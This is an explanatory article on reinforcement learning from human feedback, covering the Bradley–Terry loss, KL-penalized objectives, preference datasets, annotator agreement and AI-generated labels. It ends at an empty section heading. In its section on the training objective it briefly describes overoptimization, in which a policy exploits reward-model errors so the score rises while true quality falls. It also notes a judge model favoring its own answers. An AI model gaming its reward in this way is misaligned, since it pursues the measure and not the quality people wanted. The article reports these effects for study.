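# Training reward models from pairwise preference comparisons and measuring the gap to a teacher

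## What are reward models, preference comparisons and teachers?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. It usually learns from preference comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Once the network predicts those choices reasonably well, developers use its scores to train the language model further, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this literature, a teacher is a person or reference model that supplies part of the training signal, and researchers often report the gap between a trained model and its teacher. This gap is harder to interpret than it looks because teachers have several different roles.

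### One post, two summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a Reddit post in which a nervous 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first real date, which is the next day. He and the girl, whom he met at a festival, will cycle to the beach. Two language models summarized the post. Summary A mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and his question about what to bring and do. Summary B leaves out how they met but mentions the first date, the bicycles, his nerves and his request for tips.

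The post is the prompt, and each summary is a completion, an answer that a language model writes to a prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible completion and produces text by sampling from those probabilities, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over completions for each prompt. Training shifts the probabilities, for instance so that summaries like B come up more often than summaries like A.

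Most readers can say within seconds which of the two summaries they prefer. Giving summary A a mark out of seven is harder, because the reader has to decide what a five means and apply that standard to hundreds of other posts, and other readers have to use the same standard. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They also tested whether comparisons train a network better than scores when the labels contain no human error. Comparisons worked better on simulated robots, probably because the true rewards varied so much in scale that a network struggled to predict them directly. Neither kind of label was consistently better on Atari video games, so the main argument for comparisons is still that people can make them more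 consistently.

A label that ranks B above A doesn't show whether B is slightly or far better, or whether both are poor. A network can recover some of this from many overlapping judgments, but only as differences between scores. The zero point is arbitrary, so developers have to set it by hand.

### The training loop

Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. This supervised fine-tuning produces a policy that can do the task passably. That policy also serves as the reference policy, the fixed starting point for measuring how far later training moves the model.

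Next, human labelers compare sampled completions. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of two completions to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A reward model is then trained to reproduce the labelers' choices. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, or score, for a prompt and completion. Training pushes the preferred completion's score above the rejected one's. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers one completion is the logistic function of its score minus the other's. For example, if the reward model gives summary B a score of 1.2 and summary A a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that about 69 labelers in 100 would choose B.

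In the last step, the policy writes completions to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring completions become more probable. Nobody reads these completions, which saves human labor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000, with no human labels, for the reinforcement learning. Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards, except that developers have to learn the reward model from people.

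They can then repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's completions and refitting the reward model. On-policy data are completions sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Using them means the reward model is trained on the kind of text that the policy now produces, which may differ a good deal from what it produced at the start.

A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N completions to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires no further training of the policy, but each answer takes N times as much compute to generate.

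### What the policy maximizes

If the score were a perfect measure of quality, the policy could simply maximize it. It is not, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt from a collection D, y is a completion, π is the policy, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score the policy would earn if it answered every prompt in the collection many times.

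The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over completions sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on completions that the reference policy would rarely produce. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. If β is 0.2, an extra nat of divergence lowers the objective unless the reward rises by at least 0.2 points.

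If summaries A and B were the only possible completions and the reference policy wrote each half the time, the best policy under this objective would multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results to add up to one. With β at 1, it would write B 69 percent of the time, the same as the predicted split among labelers, and move 0.07 nats from the reference policy. With β at 0.2, it would write B 98 percent of the time and move 0.60 nats. With no penalty, it would always write B, however slight the preference for B. A real policy has far too many possible completions for anyone to calculate this directly, so developers approach the optimum through sampling and small adjustments.

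Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps completions close to the kind the reward model saw in training. The second purpose matters because a reward model's scores for unfamiliar text can be badly wrong, and a policy trained hard to raise the score tends to find such text. The score then keeps rising while true quality falls, a problem called overoptimization. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Without it, their models got worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation.

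### From simulated robots to chatbots

Learning from human rankings was already an established line of research when Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks, training policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The reward model kept learning from these choices, which covered less than 1 percent of what the agent did. On the simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ones that learned from the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a skill that would be hard to define with a formula, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

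The same experiments showed why new comparisons are needed throughout training. When the team used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which made rallies very long.

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models that produced summaries and other text, but found that their labelers were rewarding something other than what the researchers wanted. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored labelers more closely, used larger models, and collected comparisons in big batches. In 61 percent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of the team's 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those Reddit users had written for their own posts. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the human summaries. Part of the advantage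 came from the feedback-trained policies writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of the team's 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65 percent of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from one task to almost anything that customers typed into OpenAI's service. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a carefully written set of examples. The method became famous with ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, the textbook containing the chapter on reward models, now presents it as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

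### What a teacher supplies, and what the gap to it means

Ground truth is the quality one actually wants from a policy. For Stiennon and colleagues, it was short summaries that were as good as possible in the researchers' own judgment. They could not judge enough pairs of summaries themselves, so they hired labelers, who agreed with them 77 percent of the time. A reward model was then trained to approximate the labelers' judgments, and the policy was trained to score highly on the reward model. Each of these steps can lose some information about the ground truth, and teachers can come in at different steps.

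Some teachers write answers. The Reddit users did this without knowing they were teachers, and today the writer is often a stronger language model. The model that learns from the teacher is the student, and training it to reproduce the teacher's behavior is distillation. A student can learn from the teacher's completions, its probabilities for each token, or its labels. A student can differ from an answer-writing teacher in behavior and in quality, and people easily confuse the two gaps. The KL divergence between the two models can express the gap in behavior, and it is zero only if they write the same things equally often. A judge (a person or model that compares completions for evaluation) assesses the gap in quality by reading the student's and the teacher's answers to the same prompt. A student may behave very differently from its teacher and still write equally good summaries. It may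 also write better ones, as the 61 percent result shows, which changes the sign of the quality gap.

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so it can be set to the average score of human-written examples. Stiennon and colleagues used human reference summaries for this, and Ouyang and colleagues used their labelers' demonstrations. A policy's average score then estimates how far the policy is above or below the people who wrote the examples. But the estimate comes from the same reward model whose scores the policy was trained to raise.

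Other teachers only label pairs. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from preferences, uses "teacher" in this sense and allows that the teacher may be irrational. Because such a teacher writes nothing to compare with a policy's output, the natural student is the reward model, and the gap is the share of pairs on which it disagrees with the teacher's labels. That share has to be judged against how often labelers disagree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model, trained on Reddit posts, agreed with labelers on 66.5 percent of pairs of news summaries, close to the 66.9 percent on which the labelers agreed with one another.

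The same group can fill several of these roles. Ouyang and colleagues hired roughly 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations, ranked the completions and carried out the main evaluations. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labelers and themselves. As a check, they brought in a separate set of labelers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did.

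In an experiment, a teacher can also replace human judgment entirely. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their tests with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Later work on language models uses a gold reward model, a fixed reward model that is treated as ground truth and labels the pairs used to train a second reward model. Because the teacher is then right by definition, a policy's shortfall on the gold score measures what the learning process lost, with no human error mixed in, and researchers can compute it for as many completions as they like. People may not agree with the gold score, however. In Christiano and colleagues' tests with one four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

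Finally, the teacher may know less than the student. Stiennon and colleagues were already interested in tasks where people cannot easily tell a good completion from a bad one, and researchers can imitate that situation by having a small model label pairs for a larger one. Some of the small model's labels will be wrong. If the larger model reproduces every label, it closes the gap to its teacher but also learns the teacher's mistakes. Researchers hope the student will do much better than its teacher, so the relevant gap is between the student and the same model trained on correct labels.

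## Where do the comparisons come from?

To collect comparisons for training a reward model, developers have to choose prompts, choose models to write the completions, show the completions to annotators, record the judgments and discard those that look unreliable. Developers of four public datasets handled these steps very differently. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) created the HH-RLHF dataset by having crowdworkers chat with models at Anthropic. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the annotator. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, used human annotators, many of them hired for their expertise. LMArena (2025) released a large batch of votes from its website, where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. *Context-dependent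 agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that the release covers April to July 2025 and 126 languages.

| Dataset | Prompts | Completions | Annotator | Recorded judgment | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' live chats | Mostly versions of one 52-billion-parameter model | The crowdworker in the chat | The more helpful (or more harmful) of two, with a strength | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |
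| UltraFeedback | 63,967 from six public datasets | Four per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | Scores from 1 to 5 on four aspects | 340,025 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Logs of real chatbot use | Two per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | Three to five paid people per pair | Six degrees of preference, or "neither valid" | 40,476 pairs |
| Arena 140K | Visitors' own | Two per prompt, from 53 models | The visitor who wrote the prompt | A winner, a tie, or both bad | 135,634 votes |

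### Prompts and completions

In HH-RLHF, a crowdworker typed a message, read two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which made the conversations steadily worse. Bai and colleagues came to think this made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless, and they recommended having crowdworkers pick the better reply instead.

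The team also changed which models wrote the replies over time. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used the team's starting model. For the next 52,000, an early reward model usually picked the best of 16 samples to show crowdworkers. The last 22,000 came from policies that the team retrained about once a week. Better replies were useful because the reward models were less accurate when both replies in a pair were good, and the early data contained few such pairs.

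Using many different models can also teach a reward model to reward chattiness and formatting, if every chatty, heavily formatted completion comes from a strong model. Cui and colleagues therefore included several sizes of model from the same family, so that similar styles appeared at different levels of quality. They also added a randomly chosen instruction, such as a principle about honesty, to each prompt to make the completions more varied.

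### Recording and filtering judgments

Some developers don't let annotators declare a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the HelpSteer3 data, left the option out so that annotators would look harder for small differences. The annotators had also rated each completion out of five for helpfulness. In 45.5 percent of pairs with equal ratings, they still consistently preferred one completion, so the comparisons picked up differences that the ratings had missed.

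Recording how strongly annotators prefer one completion over another adds information, but different groups may use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3, one company's annotators handled the general, science and coding prompts and mostly reported clear preferences. Another company's annotators handled the multilingual prompts and chose "slightly better" far more often. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the completions. Bai and colleagues used strength only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

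Both HelpSteer teams filtered by agreement. They kept the three judgments closest to one another for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. For example, four judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop the pair. This removed about 10 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Another 22 percent averaged roughly zero, and the team left them out of training too. Bai and colleagues spot-checked crowdworkers' writing instead of filtering by agreement, assuming that people who had interesting conversations would also judge well. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80 percent of their data.

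### How often annotators agree

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements most. The raw judgments scored 0.489. Filtering raised this to 0.843, and dropping the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's 0.89 was also measured after filtering. Because the filter removes the judgments that disagree most, these high scores describe the cleaned labels and are weak evidence of how often people agree before filtering.

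Unfiltered agreement is usually much lower. Annotators guessing between two completions would agree 50 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of HH-RLHF pairs.

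The Arena data has just one vote per pair, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry on the release, notes that prompts almost never recur, so measuring agreement requires other people to judge the same pairs. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that visitors agreed with experts 72 to 83 percent of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 79.4 percent of the time in one matchup and 89.8 percent in another. The experts had to check facts with a search engine. They disagreed with each other mostly because the prompt had no correct answer. Most of the additional disagreement with visitors arose because the visitors missed factual errors. Bai and colleagues saw the same weakness in their crowdworkers, who often preferred replies containing links that didn't work.

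Ties lower agreement further. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, users and experts agreed on 72 percent of votes when ties were excluded and 56 percent when they were included. Experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 77 and 59 percent. The two groups' overall scores for the models still had a correlation of 0.88, because individual errors largely cancel out when many votes go into each score. They cancel out less when a reward model has to judge a single pair.

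### What disagreement means for a reward model's accuracy

Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers the more popular completion in a pair. A model that sees only the prompt and the two completions can't predict a randomly chosen annotator's label more than p of the time. Two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If A is the average agreement rate over all pairs and C is the highest accuracy any reward model could reach on single labels, then

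$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 72.6 and 83.6 percent. The ceiling is 72.6 percent if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6 percent if every pair is equally contentious. A good reward model can predict people's labels better than those people predict one another's, because it learns the group's typical preference rather than each person's slips. In a check on about 320 pairs, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

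Collecting more labels per pair helps when disagreement comes from carelessness. If, in every pair, 83.6 percent of annotators prefer the same completion, a majority vote of three picks that completion 93 percent of the time. But if people are evenly split because their tastes differ, neither label is correct and extra votes don't help. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings per pair for open-ended prompts and found some pairs on which people were split almost evenly. Scores from reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well on pairs where people disagreed.

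*DualEval* (2026) found that two reward models predicted human preferences more accurately in math than in other categories. The stronger model picked the answer people preferred in 87.5 percent of 120 Arena math pairs, compared with 72 to 74 percent of pairs in coding and the other categories. The weaker model did so in 71 percent of math pairs and 57 to 66 percent of pairs in the other categories. The samples are small and exclude ties, but the pattern is consistent with people agreeing more often when an answer is clearly right or wrong.

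### When ordinary users are the annotators

People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, while a hired annotator has to guess. But these users have no particular reason to choose carefully, and developers often know little about them. Arena votes, for example, are anonymous and carry no demographic information, so the language of the prompt is the only available way to group voters (*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, 2026).

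Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless users without checking any of their labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li suggest taking one response from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. Careful users should prefer A more often than not, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. In their model, the probability that user j chooses A is

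$$P_j(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A about 37 times in 50, and a user with η = 0.2 chooses it about 27 times. If μ is 0.98, the counts are 49 and 30, which are much easier to tell apart.

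Developers see only the choices, so Cai and Li estimate attentiveness with the expectation–maximization algorithm. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users and uses each person's choices to estimate how attentive that person probably is. It then updates the overall guess and repeats until the estimates settle. Choices alone can't always separate attentiveness from μ, because a fully attentive user with a μ of 0.6 chooses A as often as a mostly careless user with a μ of 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everyone and that developers already know it, for example because experts have labeled a few dozen pairs.

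The researchers tested the method on simulated users, typically 400 people with 50 labels each. Attentive choices came from a reward model, and the rest were coin flips. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy using preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With UltraFeedback prompts, keeping only the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 63 to 67 percent in one simulated population and from 58 to 64 percent in another. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the gains were six percentage points and one percentage point. When both responses came from the same model, filtering didn't help, although perfect knowledge of who was attentive would have raised the win rate from 59 to 67 percent.

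Real users would be harder to sort. Someone who asks easy questions that both models answer well might choose A only half the time and look careless. A careful reader who likes the weaker model's style might look careless too, and the filter would then remove an unusual taste along with the noise. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies, but their main results don't test this on people.

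### Labeling by a teacher model

A labeling teacher avoids the problem of inattentive users and costs less than hired annotators. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a language model were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. Their prompt begins with instructions, sometimes followed by worked examples, and then gives the text and the two completions. It ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". They take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one.

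The order of the completions can affect the result, especially with small models. Lee and colleagues therefore query the teacher twice, once in each order, and average the two probabilities. If the teacher gives completion A a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This soft label marks the pair as close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit is a score difference of about 0.4, whereas with a hard label for A, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew.

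Asking the teacher to explain its reasoning before choosing usually raised its agreement with human labels slightly. Worked examples helped it judge harmlessness but not summaries or helpfulness. The teacher's size mattered more. On summaries, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model agreed with people 78.0 percent of the time, the next size down 73.8 percent and the smallest 62.7 percent. Lee and colleagues compare the 78 percent with the 73 to 77 percent agreement among humans on the same dataset. That comparison somewhat favors the model, because they tested it only on pairs for which the human annotator had been highly confident.

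Human evaluators compared policies trained on these AI labels, and policies trained on human labels, with a policy trained only by supervised fine-tuning. For summaries, they preferred the policy trained on AI labels 71 percent of the time and the one trained on human labels 73 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Training on AI labels reduced harm more, with evaluators rating 88 percent of the replies harmless, against 76 percent with human labels.

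To build UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score completions instead of choosing between them. It saw all four completions to a prompt at once, along with written criteria for each score, and had to explain its scores. A reward model trained only on these scores predicted human choices 66.8 percent of the time on average across four datasets with human labels. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models that wrote the completions. This could bias the scores, because GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues note. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescored several preference datasets with an independent reward model, which often gave a higher score to the completion that UltraFeedback labeled as worse. That model makes mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't show which label is wrong.

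One response is to use both human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues saw no improvement over human labels alone when they mixed the two. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes newer methods that use a small set of good human labels to correct biases in a large set of AI labels, with mathematical guarantees of recovering human preferences.

### Getting more than a label from the teacher

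A teacher can do much more than label which completion is better. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also has the teacher rewrite completions and rate how much better one is than another. Four smaller models first write completions, and the teacher scores two of them from 1 to 10. The teacher then compares the lower-scoring completion with one it wrote itself, explains what is wrong with the lower-scoring one, and corrects it with as few changes as possible. In one example, the task is to get the last element of a Python list. The rejected completion gives `L[0]`, which is the first element, and the teacher changes it to `L[-1]`. The two completions are otherwise identical, so a reward model can't tell them apart by length or style.

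The teacher then scores its corrected version after being shown the score it gave the original. Zhou and colleagues keep the pair if the score improves enough, and train the reward model to match the difference between the two scores, using squared error as the loss. For example, if the teacher's scores are 4 and 8, the reward model's scores should also differ by 4. They also train the reward model to keep predicting the teacher's text, which is meant to preserve the reward model's general knowledge of language.

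The experiments used 10,000 prompts and a 3-billion-parameter student. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher, training on plain labels gave 71.8 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of choosing the better completion. Matching the score differences raised accuracy to 75.7 percent. Adding the corrected completions raised it to 78.7 percent, and adding the text prediction raised it to 80.2 percent. The teacher itself scored 83.9 percent. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the full method raised accuracy from 70.3 to 79.5 percent.

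The score differences may reflect the procedure as much as the completions. When Zhou and colleagues left the teacher's earlier score and explanation out of the prompt, the teacher often gave the original completion and its correction equal or nearly equal scores. A teacher may score a correction much higher simply because it has just explained why the original needed fixing. Still, including that context raised the student's RewardBench accuracy from 75.8 to 78.7 percent, so the larger differences were useful for training even if they were exaggerated.

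Zhou and colleagues also trained policies with the resulting reward models. With one reinforcement learning algorithm and prompts from HH-RLHF, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.9 percent to 17.9 percent with plain GPT-4o labels and to 20.1 percent with the full method. GPT-4o also judged the test, which may have favored policies trained on its preferences.

### Better labels or better answers?

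The starting policy in that experiment was trained on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5, which is older and weaker than GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) that this common arrangement makes AI feedback look more useful than it is. If GPT-3.5 writes the examples and GPT-4 supplies the labels, the labels may help mainly by making up for weak examples.

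One study separated the choice of model that wrote the example completions from the choice of model that labeled the comparisons. It fine-tuned several models on completions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, using the same prompts throughout. For AI feedback, it used 10 percent of the prompts for fine-tuning and the other 90 percent for DPO, with labels from GPT-4 or Claude. The labeling model also judged the final results. When the initial fine-tuning used GPT-3.5's completions, AI feedback raised win rates by more than ten percentage points for most models. But fine-tuning alone on completions from the labeling model did as well or better. When that stronger model supplied both the completions and the labels, the feedback added little or nothing.

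Sharma and colleagues suggest that a weak policy writes too few good completions for preference training to reinforce. In their simulation with 100 possible actions, the teacher usually chose actions around the 80th percentile and the student around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from perfectly labeled pairs of the student's own actions. The language model experiments were more favorable to AI feedback because each pair included one of the teacher's completions, but imitation still did about as well.

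The result doesn't carry over neatly to human feedback. People find it much easier to recognize a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, while a language model often needs less compute to write an answer than to compare two. AI feedback also doesn't always need a stronger labeler. Lee and colleagues used the same model as the labeler and the starting policy, and had the labeler score replies directly during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. In helpful dialogue, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 66 percent of the time.

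*RM-Distiller* used both kinds of reward model to train the same starting policy, so its results show that a more informative use of the teacher can improve on plain labels. They don't show whether either kind of reward model was worth the effort compared with imitating the teacher. To test that, Zhou and colleagues would have had to fine-tune the policy on GPT-4o's own completions and then see whether GPT-4o's labels still improved it.

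## How do ranked answers become a reward model?

A labeler's ranking records only the order of some answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, including those no labeler has seen. Developers therefore assume that hidden scores produce the labelers' choices, and train a network to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### From choices to a loss

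The Bradley–Terry model gives each completion a positive strength p. The probability that a labeler prefers completion i to completion j is i's share of their combined strength, so a completion three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. A network's output can be negative, so developers write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) gives

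$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and the score difference is the logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.731.

This curve is an assumption about how labelers vary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from a more general model, in which each completion has a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the difference between two such scores follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped.

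The best scores are those that give the whole set of recorded choices the highest probability. Taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The result is the standard loss, where y_c is the chosen completion, y_r is the rejected one and θ stands for the network's parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

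As Lambert points out, the logarithm must be taken before averaging, because maximizing the average probability is a different problem. If the network's probability for a recorded choice falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the average probability hardly changes, but the loss on that pair rises by 2.3, so this loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

If the network scores the chosen completion 1 point higher than the rejected one, it gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the label is reversed, that probability is 0.269 and the loss is 1.313. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing at random.

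### The network and one training step

A language model's last layer converts its internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds the results into one score. The head computes this score from the representation at the last token, because the model processes text from left to right and only that representation can reflect the whole completion.

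In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarization system and documented its implementation choices. They read the reward model's score at the end-of-text token. The model also produces scores at earlier tokens, but these were almost always negative, and they were meaningless because the loss was never applied to them. A summary without the end token therefore has no valid score, so they gave it a fixed reward of −1 during reinforcement learning.

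In each training step, the network scores both completions in every pair of a batch. Huang and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs. The training program computes the loss and its gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues made only one pass through their 92,858 comparisons, which Lambert describes as the most common practice, because further passes encourage the network to memorize its training pairs.

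Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the network currently scores them 1, 2, 0 and −1. It has A and B the wrong way round. The ranking gives six pairs:

| Recorded preference | Score difference | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| A over D | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
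| B over D | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The average loss is 0.374, and more than half of it comes from the one misordered pair. With Δ for the score difference, the gradient for a single pair is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_c} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_r} = 1-\sigma(\Delta).$$

Each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by the same amount, the probability the network gave to the wrong outcome. That push is 0.731 for A over B but only 0.047 for B over D. Over all six pairs, the pushes add up to +1.12 for A, −0.56 for B, −0.12 for C and −0.44 for D. D moves down even though it is already last, because the loss keeps falling as the score gap in a correctly ordered pair widens.

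These are pushes on scores, and the network can change its scores only by changing its parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that this introduces a distortion. If h is the internal representation that the head reads, the size of the gradient for the head's weights w is

$$\|\nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}\| = (1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\|h_c-h_r\|.$$

The first factor is the prediction error, which ought to determine the size of the update. The second is the distance between the two completions' representations. When the completions are nearly identical, this distance is small and the update is weak, even if the network ranked them wrongly. The Python answers `L[0]` and `L[-1]` from the previous section could have this problem. A refusal and a compliant answer have very different representations, so they produce a large update.

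Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs with about the same prediction error, gradients grew steadily with distance. In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. To correct this, they weight each pair by the average distance divided by that pair's distance. In tests on two small language models and two sets of 80,000 pairs, this improved overall accuracy, with gains of more than 5 percent on reasoning. The weighting could also amplify noise, since some pairs are close because neither answer is better.

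### Why a score is not a grade

Adding 10 to the scores of A, B, C and D leaves all six differences unchanged, along with every probability and loss in the table. More generally, the constant can be different for each prompt:

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+k(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+k(x)\big) = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

The training data therefore cannot determine k(x), so an answer that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. Doubling all the scores changes the predictions, however, so the size of the difference between two answers' scores on the same prompt is meaningful.

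In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a reward model scored a Reddit user's own summary of a post at −1.66 and a trained policy's summary of the same post at 2.87. The scores are meaningful mainly in comparison, and their difference of 4.53 means the model predicts that about 99 in 100 labelers would choose the policy's summary.

Setting the average score of human-written examples to zero shifts all scores by the same constant, so scores still aren't comparable across prompts. Offsets between prompts don't change the optimal policy under the penalized objective, because an offset multiplies the weight of every completion to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But if a developer keeps every training example that scores above some threshold, the offsets may cause the threshold to partly select prompts instead of good answers.

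### Keeping a ranking together

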